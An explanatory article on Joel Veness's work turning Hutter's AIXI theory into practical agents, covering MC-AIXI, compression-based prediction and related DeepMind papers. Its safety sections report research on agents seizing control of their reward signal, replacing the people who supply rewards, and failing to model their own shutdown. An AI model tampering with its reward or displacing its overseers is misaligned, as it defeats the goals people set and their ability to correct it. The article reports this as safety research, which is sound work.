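# Joel Veness and the building of practical agents from Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI

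## AIXI and Veness's part in making it practical

Joel Veness is an Australian computer scientist who led the first workable approximation of AIXI and later worked at Google DeepMind on learning systems built around prediction and compression. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It is a single formula that specifies what an agent with unlimited computing power should do next in an environment it starts out knowing nothing about. No computer can run AIXI, but in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) asked whether the theory could still guide the design of an agent that does run.

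### The agent and its history

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In each cycle of interaction, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The observation might be a camera image, and the reward might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 the rest of the time (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can up to some horizon.

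The agent's only information is its history, the full sequence of its past actions and percepts. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation, or some compact "state", holds everything relevant to the future, but AIXI does not. An environment is any rule that gives the probability of each possible percept from the history and the latest action, provided that an action cannot alter earlier percepts. The theory's one real restriction beyond this is that some computer program could generate the environment's responses.

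### The formula, term by term

At cycle *t*, looking *m* cycles ahead, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. It is easiest to read from the right. The letter *q* is a program and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given the agent's actions as input, *q* prints a sequence of percepts, so each program amounts to a complete hypothesis about how the environment works. The last sum takes in only those programs whose output matches every percept received so far, followed by the particular future under consideration. A program that gets one past percept wrong drops out for good, and this elimination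 is how AIXI learns.

Each surviving program *q* has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore has 1/1,024 of its weight. The weight is also the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presents the scheme as combining two old maxims: Epicurus's, to keep every hypothesis that fits the data, and Occam's, to prefer the simple ones. The programs are deterministic, but noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

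The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards along one possible future. To its left, maxima over the agent's actions alternate with sums over the percepts the environment might return. This is expectimax, which resembles a chess program's lookahead but averages over percepts instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

A small example shows why the alternation matters. Suppose two programs remain, one two bits shorter than the other, so their weights are 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. Both give a reward of 1 for action A. Action B gives 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one cycle left, A gives 1 and B gives 0.8 on average, so the agent takes A. With two cycles left, it does better to start with B. Four times in five it gets 0, learns that the shorter program is right and switches to A, for a total of 1. One time in five it gets 4 and repeats B, for a total of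 8. The average total is 2.4, whereas an agent that had to choose both actions in advance could do no better than taking A twice, for a total of 2.

So AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, contrasts this with the common practice of giving an agent extra reward for novelty. AIXI tries something unfamiliar only when it expects the information to lead to more reward later, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment.

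### Predicting is compressing

The AIXI formula combines prediction and planning, and Veness and colleagues separate the two so that they can approximate each by its own method. The weighted sum over programs is the predictive part, giving a probability for each percept that might follow an action. The alternating maxima and sums use these probabilities for planning.

AIXI's predicting half is an extreme case of a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages many models. Each model starts with a prior weight. After every percept, the mixture multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model had given that percept, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Models that predict well come to dominate. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the Bayesian mixture over all computable models, with more prior weight on those with shorter programs. Hutter let the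 models depend on the agent's actions as well.

Log loss is the natural score for such a predictor. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so an event given probability 1/8 scores 3 bits and an event given 1/1,024 scores 10. This score is also the length of the ideal codeword for the event, and a standard technique called arithmetic coding can store a whole sequence in almost exactly the total number of bits. A predictor with low log loss is therefore a good compressor. Conversely, a scheme that stores a file in 300 bits has in effect given that file a probability of 2 to the minus 300. Hutter has funded a prize for compressing a body of text from Wikipedia, on the reasoning that a program cannot compress an encyclopedia very far without capturing much of the regularity in what the encyclopedia describes.

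Compression also makes it easy to see why mixtures work. A mixture gives a whole history at least the probability that any one of its models gives it, multiplied by that model's prior weight. The mixture therefore needs at most a fixed number of bits more than the model to encode the history. For a model with prior weight 1/1,024, that number is 10, whether the history has a hundred percepts or a billion.

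The main guarantee for AIXI's predictions is a bound on their total squared error, which is the sum over all cycles of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible percept. The expected total is at most the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) times the true environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of its shortest description as a program. If that description takes 1,000 bits, the expected total stays below 694, even over an endless run. On average, then, fewer than 70,000 cycles can have squared errors above 0.01, and the remaining predictions are close to the truth. Veness and colleagues prove a version for any Bayesian mixture, including ones small enough to compute, so a builder who replaces Solomonoff induction with a mixture that takes less computation still has a bound on its error. That bound depends on the prior weight of the best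 model in the mixture and on how far that model departs from the truth. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, it contains no good model.

The guarantee covers predictions along the path the agent actually takes, and it does not extend to rewards. Hutter showed in 2003 that a passive sequence predictor loses little compared with one that knows the true probabilities, but he conceded that no acting agent can have a comparable bound, because some actions can't be undone. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to none, with no way back and nothing in its history to tell them apart. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is a world in which it picks the wrong door, and perfect prediction afterwards can't help it. Learning theorists often assume there are no such traps, but AIXI's setting allows them. That seems the more honest choice for a theory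 of agents in general, though it rules out the strongest kind of theorem the theory could otherwise have.

### A standard of behaviour, not an algorithm

Prediction is the harder of the two jobs to make practical, because exact prediction is impossible in principle. To weigh every program consistent with the history, a computer would have to determine which programs will eventually print that history, and some programs run forever without giving any sign that they will. The length of the shortest program for a given string is uncomputable for the same reason. A computer can keep finding shorter programs, but it cannot in general verify that it has found the shortest. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure exists whose answers approach the right one, but there is no way to tell when they are close enough to stop.

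Planning is impossible in practice because there are too many futures to search. Given a computable predictor and a finite horizon, a computer could in principle search them all, but each cycle multiplies their number by the number of actions times the number of percepts. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, looking ahead ten cycles means searching 64^10 futures, more than a billion billion.

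Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to a length *l* that run for at most a time *t* per cycle. Hutter argues that it is superior to any other agent within the same limits, but its running time grows as *t* times 2 to the power *l*. At a length of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2 to the power *l* exceeds a million trillion trillion.

Veness and colleagues treat AIXI as an "optimality notion", a definition of the best behaviour with unlimited computation. They compare it to minimax in decision theory, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and to empirical risk minimisation in machine learning, the rule of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Both rules have guided the design of many programs without being programs themselves. Treating AIXI this way lets a designer examine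 how any shortcut falls short of the ideal, which is hard to do for a method developed only by trial and error.

AIXI is optimal in a narrow sense. As Genewein and colleagues put it, AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Other agents can beat it in particular environments. In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected no agent could learn to solve problems significantly faster than AIXI, a stronger claim that he did not present as a theorem.

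The average also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a programming language with chess built in makes chess worlds simple and gives them a large weight. The lengths of the shortest programs on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, the size of an interpreter that translates one machine's language into the other's. This constant has little effect over very long histories but can affect the results for short ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also note the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a system meant to be useful in ours.

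Another flaw is that AIXI cannot reason about itself as part of its environment, or about a second AIXI there. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues proposed an extension that allows environments containing other universal agents. Any real agent is part of the world it acts on, so for someone building one, this flaw may well matter more than the choice of universal machine.

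Opinions of the theory's practical value have cooled. In 2012 Hutter called the approximation he had published with Veness and others a practical breakthrough that was "finally muting" the complaint that his work was only theory. The 2026 report, which he also co-wrote, counts the approximation as progress but says that practical algorithms that scale are still elusive, and that modern AI arguably does not owe its advances mainly to this theory. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without showing how to build one. The report does link the theory to current practice, in that training a very large network to minimise log loss on internet text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression.

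### Veness's work

Veness came to the subject from games. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, he wrote the chess engine Bodo and then Meep, one of the first master-level programs to learn how to evaluate positions entirely from playing itself. His 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales combined that work with the approximation of AIXI, and the wiki lists Hutter among its five supervisors, with Kee Siong Ng, Alan Blair, William Uther and John Lloyd. A journal paper on the agent known as MC-AIXI appeared the same year, with Veness as first of five authors. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher under Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta before moving to Google DeepMind. He was working there by May 2015, when Oxford Talks' *Joel Veness* page announced a talk on *Compress and Control*, a reinforcement learning method based on compression. He was also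 first of five authors on that paper, which came out as a preprint in 2014 and at a conference in 2015. He was third of four authors on the Arcade Learning Environment (2013), a test bed of Atari games, and fifth of nineteen on the 2015 *Nature* paper about an agent that learned to play such games at a human level.

Veness's place in the author lists then shifts, according to his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. He is sixth of nineteen on a 2021 report about delusions in sequence models that act, and last on three papers that bring neural networks to Hutter's theory: *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023, eight authors), *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024, twelve) and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024, eleven). Last place in machine learning often marks a senior or supervising author. That fits *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, whose lead author, Elliot Catt, lists Hutter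 and Veness as supervisors in his 2022 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Author lists don't establish who had which idea, however, and the later results belong to sizeable teams. Veness was first author again, of four, on a 2025 preprint about choosing among options whose payoffs change over time. He appears to have made no public statement about AI risk in talks, interviews or open letters, so the lessons for safety come from the papers and from other people's readings of them.

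## Building and testing Monte-Carlo AIXI

MC-AIXI keeps AIXI's division into prediction and planning but replaces each part with something a workstation can run. For prediction, Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a compression algorithm from 1995 that mixes a much smaller class of models. For planning, they replaced the full expectimax with a search that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Veness, Ng and colleagues presented a first version in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* in July 2010, and the journal paper of January 2011 used a better predictor.

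### Predicting with context trees

The agent stores its history as a string of bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its basic tool is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which turns counts into a probability. After *a* zeros and *b* ones,

$$P(\text{next bit is } 1) = \frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

The estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1/2 with no data, 3/4 after a single 1, and about 0.95 after ten 1s. It never reaches 0 or 1, so the log loss on a surprising bit can be large but is always finite.

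The estimator uses only counts and ignores order, so it treats a strictly alternating string like flips of a fair coin. A prediction suffix tree fixes this by keeping separate counts for each context, meaning the last few bits before the one being predicted. A small tree might keep one pair of counts for when the last bit was 1 and another for when it was 0. A larger tree might split either case again by the bit before that. CTW is a Bayesian mixture over every such tree up to a chosen depth, and a tree's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe its shape.

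At a maximum depth of 1 there are only two trees, one with no context and one with a single bit of context, and each starts with weight 1/2. Suppose the starting context is 1 and the bits 0101 then arrive. The two trees give these bits the following probabilities:

| Bit | No context | One bit of context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 (after a 1) |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 (after a 0) |
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 (after a 1) |
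| 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 (after a 0) |
| All four | 3/128 | 9/64 |

The average of the two products is 21/256. The context tree's product is six times the other, so that tree now has 6/7 of the weight. It has counted two zeros and no ones after a 1, so it gives the next bit a 5/6 probability of being 0. The tree without context has counted two of each and gives 1/2. Weighting these by 6/7 and 1/7 gives 0 a probability of 11/14, or about 79%, so after four bits the mixture already strongly favours the alternating pattern.

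Nobody could compute this sum tree by tree at a useful depth. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and MC-AIXI used a depth of 96 in five of its nine tests. CTW gets the exact answer from a single full-depth tree with a pair of counts at every node. At each node above the bottom level, it averages the probability that the node's own estimator gives to the bits that arrived in its context with the product of the two children's results. Applying this rule once, at the root, gives the figure of 21/256. A new bit changes only the nodes on the path that matches the current context, about a hundred at depth 96, so the computation per bit stays the same as the history grows.

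Veness and colleagues adapted context tree weighting for an agent in two ways. First, the journal version gives each bit of the percept its own context tree, so that counts for reward bits don't mix with counts for observation bits. Second, the bits of an action enter the context, but the agent never predicts them or updates a count with them. The trees therefore learn what tends to follow an action, not how likely the agent is to take it, which keeps the agent from treating its own choices as evidence.

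If the next percept depends by a fixed rule on a fixed number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough to cover those cycles, the resulting predictor's total expected squared error is guaranteed to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles. The average error per cycle therefore shrinks towards zero.

### Searching imagined futures

The planner, ρUCT, adapts UCT, a search method that had already worked well in computer Go. The ρ stands for the environment model, which supplies the imagined percepts. The search builds a tree that alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where the model draws a percept, just as expectimax alternates between maxima and sums.

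Each simulation has four phases. In selection, the search starts from the real history and moves down the existing tree, choosing an action at each decision point and then drawing a percept from the model. Expansion adds a new node when the search leaves the explored part of the tree. The third phase, also called simulation, continues from that node with random actions until it reaches the horizon. Backpropagation then uses the total reward to update the running average at every node along the path. The search can stop at any point, and when time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average.

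Selection has to divide its visits between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. After trying every action at a decision point once, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward after taking action *a* in history *h*, scaled by the number of cycles left (*m*) and the range of possible rewards (β − α). The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions with fewer visits, where *T* counts visits and the constant *C* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *C* is 1 and a point has had 100 visits, 80 to an action with a scaled average of 0.6 and 20 to one with 0.5. The totals are about 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action next. As *C* increases, the search tree becomes shallower and bushier.

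The search also has to update the model's probabilities during each simulation. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and an action that gives either 0 or 4, the uncertain action was the better first move only because trying it once revealed its reward. A search that kept the probabilities fixed would calculate an expected reward of 0.8 for that action in both cycles and never try it. ρUCT therefore appends each imagined percept to the history and updates the context trees as if the agent had really received it. After each simulation, the program reverses those updates to restore the probabilities learned from the agent's real history.

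As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the model in use. Their accuracy is still limited by that model's accuracy, and planning with an inaccurate model causes further problems.

### The tests

Veness and colleagues ran the agent on nine problems: two mazes, a grid, two versions of a tiger puzzle, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pacman with restricted vision. The agent started without knowing the rules of any of them. In most, the current observation left out something important. In the grid, for example, every observation was the same, so the agent could only work out where it might be from its past moves.

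Each test had a learning phase, with many random actions, and an evaluation phase. At various points in learning, the researchers switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. They also ran two rival algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem except Pacman. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts with a scheme from the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods.

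MC-AIXI matched or beat both Active-LZ and U-Tree. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not run noughts and crosses in reasonable time because it had to list all 19,683 possible observations on every cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests limited it to about 50,000 cycles in two days. The comparison is imperfect because no public version of U-Tree existed, so the researchers wrote and tuned their own. They also chose MC-AIXI's memory depth, search horizon and exploration schedule separately for each problem, so an agent meant to be general relied on considerable manual tuning.

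A second comparison kept the predictor and replaced the tree search with one-step rollouts. This planner tries each possible first action many times, follows it with random actions, and picks the one with the highest average reward. The table gives the resources MC-AIXI needed for near-optimal play, its average reward per cycle, and the score of one-step rollouts with the same experience and number of simulations.

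| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | MC-AIXI | One-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
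| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The two Tiger problems show when deeper search matters. A tiger waits behind one door and gold behind another. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one, and −1 for listening, which gives the correct answer 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the likelier door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two that agree, the expected reward is about +6.7. An agent can choose correctly by comparing immediate rewards, so one-step rollouts do almost as well as the full search. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can only hear the tiger while seated, and must stand before it can open a door. A planner that simulates random moves after standing up will open the wrong door in half its simulations, even if it has located the tiger. That planner's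 score of −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by listening forever.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper for a certain win. This earns an average reward of 0.25 per round, which MC-AIXI achieved.

On the other problems, the two planners scored within 0.03 of each other. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest tests, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore better evidence for the predictor than for the search. Even Tiger may have needed 25,000 simulations per move more because random play swings between +10 and −100, which makes the averages noisy, than because the agent had to look far ahead. Poker needed little search, but the agent took five million cycles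 of experience to approach the best possible average of 1/18 per round.

Pacman was by far the largest problem, with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent could see only nearby walls, ghosts in direct line of sight and a few clues about food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with experience and search time. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. Nobody knows the optimal score for this version of the game, so the researchers couldn't say how far the agent fell short of it.

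Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, compared MC-AIXI with their own agent on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. Their agent also uses CTW, but to predict the total reward of the next few cycles directly, without simulating the environment or searching. It did better on all three problems for a given amount of computing time. To keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI after 10,000 cycles, a tiny fraction of the experience it needs for poker, and reduced its simulations on the grid to 40 a move, compared with 200 on the other two problems. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing. Search therefore took a lot of computing to get good results on these small problems, but the test doesn't show which agent would do better on a problem like Extended Tiger.

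### What the approximation gave up

MC-AIXI's most serious limitation is memory, because it can only learn patterns that show up in a bounded number of recent bits. Even then, it may need enormous amounts of experience if the right tree is large. Each Pacman cycle uses 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers less than four cycles. That may help explain the agent's trouble in long corridors, where everything useful happened further back. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

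The approximation also loses some of AIXI's ability to explore. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and in principle ρUCT does the same. But in the tests its horizon was between 2 and 12 cycles, and the search did not count rewards beyond that. The designers therefore made the agent act at random some of the time during learning. Under the schedule used for Pacman, it still chose more than a third of its actions at random after 100,000 cycles.

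Random action is tolerable only where mistakes are reversible, and the optimality theorem assumes that they are. It covers environments in which some way of acting would make every possible short stretch of history recur infinitely often. No error there is permanent, and an agent with a long enough life can get arbitrarily close to the best average reward. A game that restarts after each loss fits this assumption well, but much of the physical world does not. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans over its whole remaining life, which the real one can't do, and Veness and colleagues concede that their argument for applying the theorem to CTW is not completely rigorous.

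### An agent outside its world

Safety researchers have mostly argued about AIXI itself and cited MC-AIXI in passing. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes MC-AIXI in one sentence, as a program that can play Pac-Man and other simple games, and adds that some experts doubt this is a fruitful path to human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard are interested in AIXI because it is specified precisely enough to support formal arguments about agents nobody can build yet, which they compare to studying spaceflight before there were rockets capable of it. They also say that the problems they describe don't depend on infinite computation, so it is fair to ask whether MC-AIXI shares them.

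One objection is that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it models. In its formula, the agent sends out actions and receives percepts, and the world can't affect it in any other way. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Bensinger (2014) calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The post lists three symptoms: the agent can't conceive of its own end, cares only about its own inputs, and can't reason about improving itself. The usual illustration is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. Bensinger argues that a computable version would have the same problem, because it would still be a physical object that its surroundings could alter in ways its model leaves out.

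Bensinger also writes that the criticism would be refuted if an AIXI that started with no idea of death eventually acquired one. A commenter on the post suggested that this might happen to an agent running on machines in several cities, which could lose one machine and learn that it no longer sees or acts there. Another commenter doubted that the agent would have any reason to care. The first replied that even an agent with a correct picture of itself has no reason to protect its machines if losing them does not make its goals harder to reach.

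The best technical reply changes the set of hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) first examine the obvious repair, predicting actions and percepts together as one sequence. They prove that even in a world where each percept copies the preceding action, there are sequences of actions for which the predictor never settles on this rule. However, the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the agent itself might never produce such a sequence. The same predictor does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

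Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, introduced in 2015. It gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The agent's hypotheses can then describe the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, which allows for worlds containing other universal agents, builds on the same device. This answers the objection for the ideal agent but requires unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it remains unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

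MC-AIXI has the problem in a different form. It is computable, so a model could in principle describe it, but its own models are trees of recent bits, which are far too weak to reproduce a search with thousands of simulations. Every future the agent simulates also runs to the horizon with its actions carried out as chosen, so it can't represent being switched off or damaged. This did no harm in the nine tests, because the agent really was separate from its environment, and nothing in Pacman could affect the computer it ran on. A robot would not have that separation. Even there, forced exploration might be the more immediate danger, since an agent that acts at random will sometimes destroy itself regardless of what it believes.

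### An agent that values its reward signal

The other objection is that AIXI pursues the reward signal itself rather than what its designers meant the signal to measure. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of their inputs if they could. Muehlhauser and Hibbard, who describe this analysis, compare the behavior to that of rats in 1950s experiments that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey argued, also in 2011, that an agent depending on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with something more reliable.

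In 2012, Hibbard replied by proposing to define the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its inputs. Such an agent would see that tampering with its sensors leaves the world no better, so it would have no reason to do it. But it must know something about its environment beforehand. Dewey instead proposed an agent that learns what to value, given a rule for what counts as evidence about people's preferences. Both proposals help, but someone still has to specify which states of a learned model are good, or what counts as evidence. Commenters on Bensinger's post saw this as the hard part.

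This objection applies directly to MC-AIXI, whose reward is a block of one to eight bits in each percept and whose search maximises the total reward. This was harmless in the tests only because the agent could not change those bits except by playing the game. The ideal agent might work out from general knowledge that tampering would increase its reward. MC-AIXI would usually have to discover this by chance, but a few counts in a context tree would then be enough to make it tamper repeatedly. Hibbard's remedy would also be hard to apply to MC-AIXI, because the agent's model consists of counts of which bits follow which and contains no description of a maze, a ghost or a tiger for a goal to refer to.

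## Replacing the predictor and the planner with trained networks

MC-AIXI could learn only patterns that fit within about a hundred recent bits, and on harder problems it needed thousands of simulations per move. Veness's later work at DeepMind addressed both limits. The first step kept the compression algorithms but dropped the search. Later papers replaced the compressors with neural networks trained in advance, and then tried to avoid most of the planning.

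### Estimating an action's value with a compressor

When a planner simulates the future, small errors in its model compound from step to step. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2015), in *Compress and Control*, avoid this by turning the problem round. They want the return of an action, meaning the total reward over the next *m* steps. Instead of simulating those steps, they measure how typical the current state is of past states that led to each possible return. Bayes' rule converts the answer into an expected return:

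$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{z} z \, \frac{P(s \mid z, a)\, P(z \mid a)}{\sum_{z'} P(s \mid z', a)\, P(z' \mid a)}$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *z* a possible return. The fraction is the probability of return *z* after taking action *a* in state *s*.

The program keeps a separate compressor for each pair of return and action. Once *m* steps have passed, it can calculate the return that followed an earlier state, and it trains the matching compressor on that state. To value an action in a new state, it calculates how many bits each of that action's compressors would need to encode the state. Suppose an action in a tennis game has led equally often to winning the next point (+1) and losing it (−1). The compressor trained on screens that preceded a win needs 100 bits for the current screen, and the one trained on screens that preceded a loss needs 102. The 2-bit difference makes the screen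 four times as probable under the first compressor, so the chance of winning is 80% and the action's value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Even crude compressors gave usable results on Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent using Lempel–Ziv averaged about −0.1 after two million steps, and one that counted image patches averaged 3.3. A third, based on logistic regression, averaged only −17.9. A stronger model derived from context tree weighting reached near-optimal play in Pong and competitive scores in Freeway and Q*bert. When the researchers used the same model for tree search, their best agent never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random play in the other two games.

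A model too inaccurate for simulation was still good enough for comparing screens, though Veness and colleagues thought it was too early to generalise from this. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes a fixed way of acting, so it does not cover an agent that improves as it learns. The method also slows down as the number of possible returns grows, and they said it needed more work before they could try the full set of Atari games. The neural network in the 2015 *Nature* paper, which Veness also co-wrote, learned to play dozens of them.

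### Language models as compressors

Large language models learn by minimising log loss on text, so their training rewards compression. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested how far the models' ability to compress extends beyond text. The largest model they tested was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

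The researchers cut greyscale photographs into patches of 32 by 64 pixels and speech recordings into snippets of about 64 milliseconds. Each piece came to 2,048 bytes, which they converted into text characters that Chinchilla could take as input. The model gave a probability to each possible next chunk of text, and an arithmetic coder used those probabilities to produce a compressed file. The researchers did not retrain Chinchilla on images or sound, so it had to pick up the patterns in each piece from that piece's earlier bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, for a gigabyte of each kind of data.

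| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla's figures are better in the paper's abstract (43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech) than in its results table. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small network is a transformer like Chinchilla, but has 3.2 million parameters. It more than doubled the size of images and speech, because it had learned the patterns of Wikipedia and made confident wrong predictions about other kinds of data. The transformer design alone therefore doesn't produce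 a general predictor.

The last row includes the model's size because anyone decompressing the file needs a copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Its compressed images are smaller than PNG's by about a tenth of the original size, so it would have to compress some 1.3 terabytes of images to make up for its own size. The raw percentage measures how well a trained model adapts to unfamiliar data, while the adjusted one is closer to Solomonoff induction, which penalises every hypothesis for its full length. Delétang and colleagues mention a third method, which counts only the training script and has the receiver repeat the training. This penalises large networks less but takes a great deal of computation.

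In a follow-up, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss, Veness and a fourth author looked for networks small enough to beat standard compressors even when the network's own size counts toward the compressed total. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or a mixture. The models took up between 0.8 and 40.3 megabytes, at most about 4% of the gigabyte they had to compress. The best one compressed audio from sources outside the training set to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Models trained on all three kinds of data did only slightly worse on each. But the small models failed to beat standard compressors on a kind of data missing from their training. Chinchilla's ability to compress images after training on text may therefore depend on its scale. The small transformers are also far too slow to replace everyday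 compression software, though the researchers did not intend them to.

### Training on random programs

A language model's training text comes from people, and it covers only a small part of what a computer could generate. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used data closer to Solomonoff's definition in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Random generation favours short programs, as Solomonoff's weights do.

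Minimising log loss on such data moves the network's predictions towards those of a Bayesian mixture, even though the network never calculates a weight for any program. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training sequences come from a program that prints only 1s, and 800 come from fair coin flips. All 200 of the first group start with 111, as do about 100 of the second. About 250 of these 300 sequences continue with another 1, so predicting a 1 with probability 5/6 gives the lowest log loss. A Bayesian mixture with prior weights of 20% and 80% gives the same probability. After 111, its weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the probability of another 1 is 2/3 plus half of 1/3, or 5/6.

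With random programs as the source, the same argument leads to Solomonoff induction, but only as the limits on program length, running time and output length grow without bound. The argument also assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training will find it, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. A further theorem shows that builders can make useful programs more common in the training data without losing universality, provided that every program still has some chance of appearing. In this language, doing so made interesting programs 137 times as common.

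The experiments compared five network designs, each in three sizes, on three kinds of data. The first kind came from randomly generated context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time into a fixed-size memory, came close. This is good evidence that a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture, though it does not show that the network computes its predictions in the same way. The second kind was 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the largest transformer did best on them. The third was the output of the random programs. Every design had a lower loss on this data than a rough estimate of Solomonoff induction's loss, and transformers trained on it also did slightly better on the algorithmic tasks.

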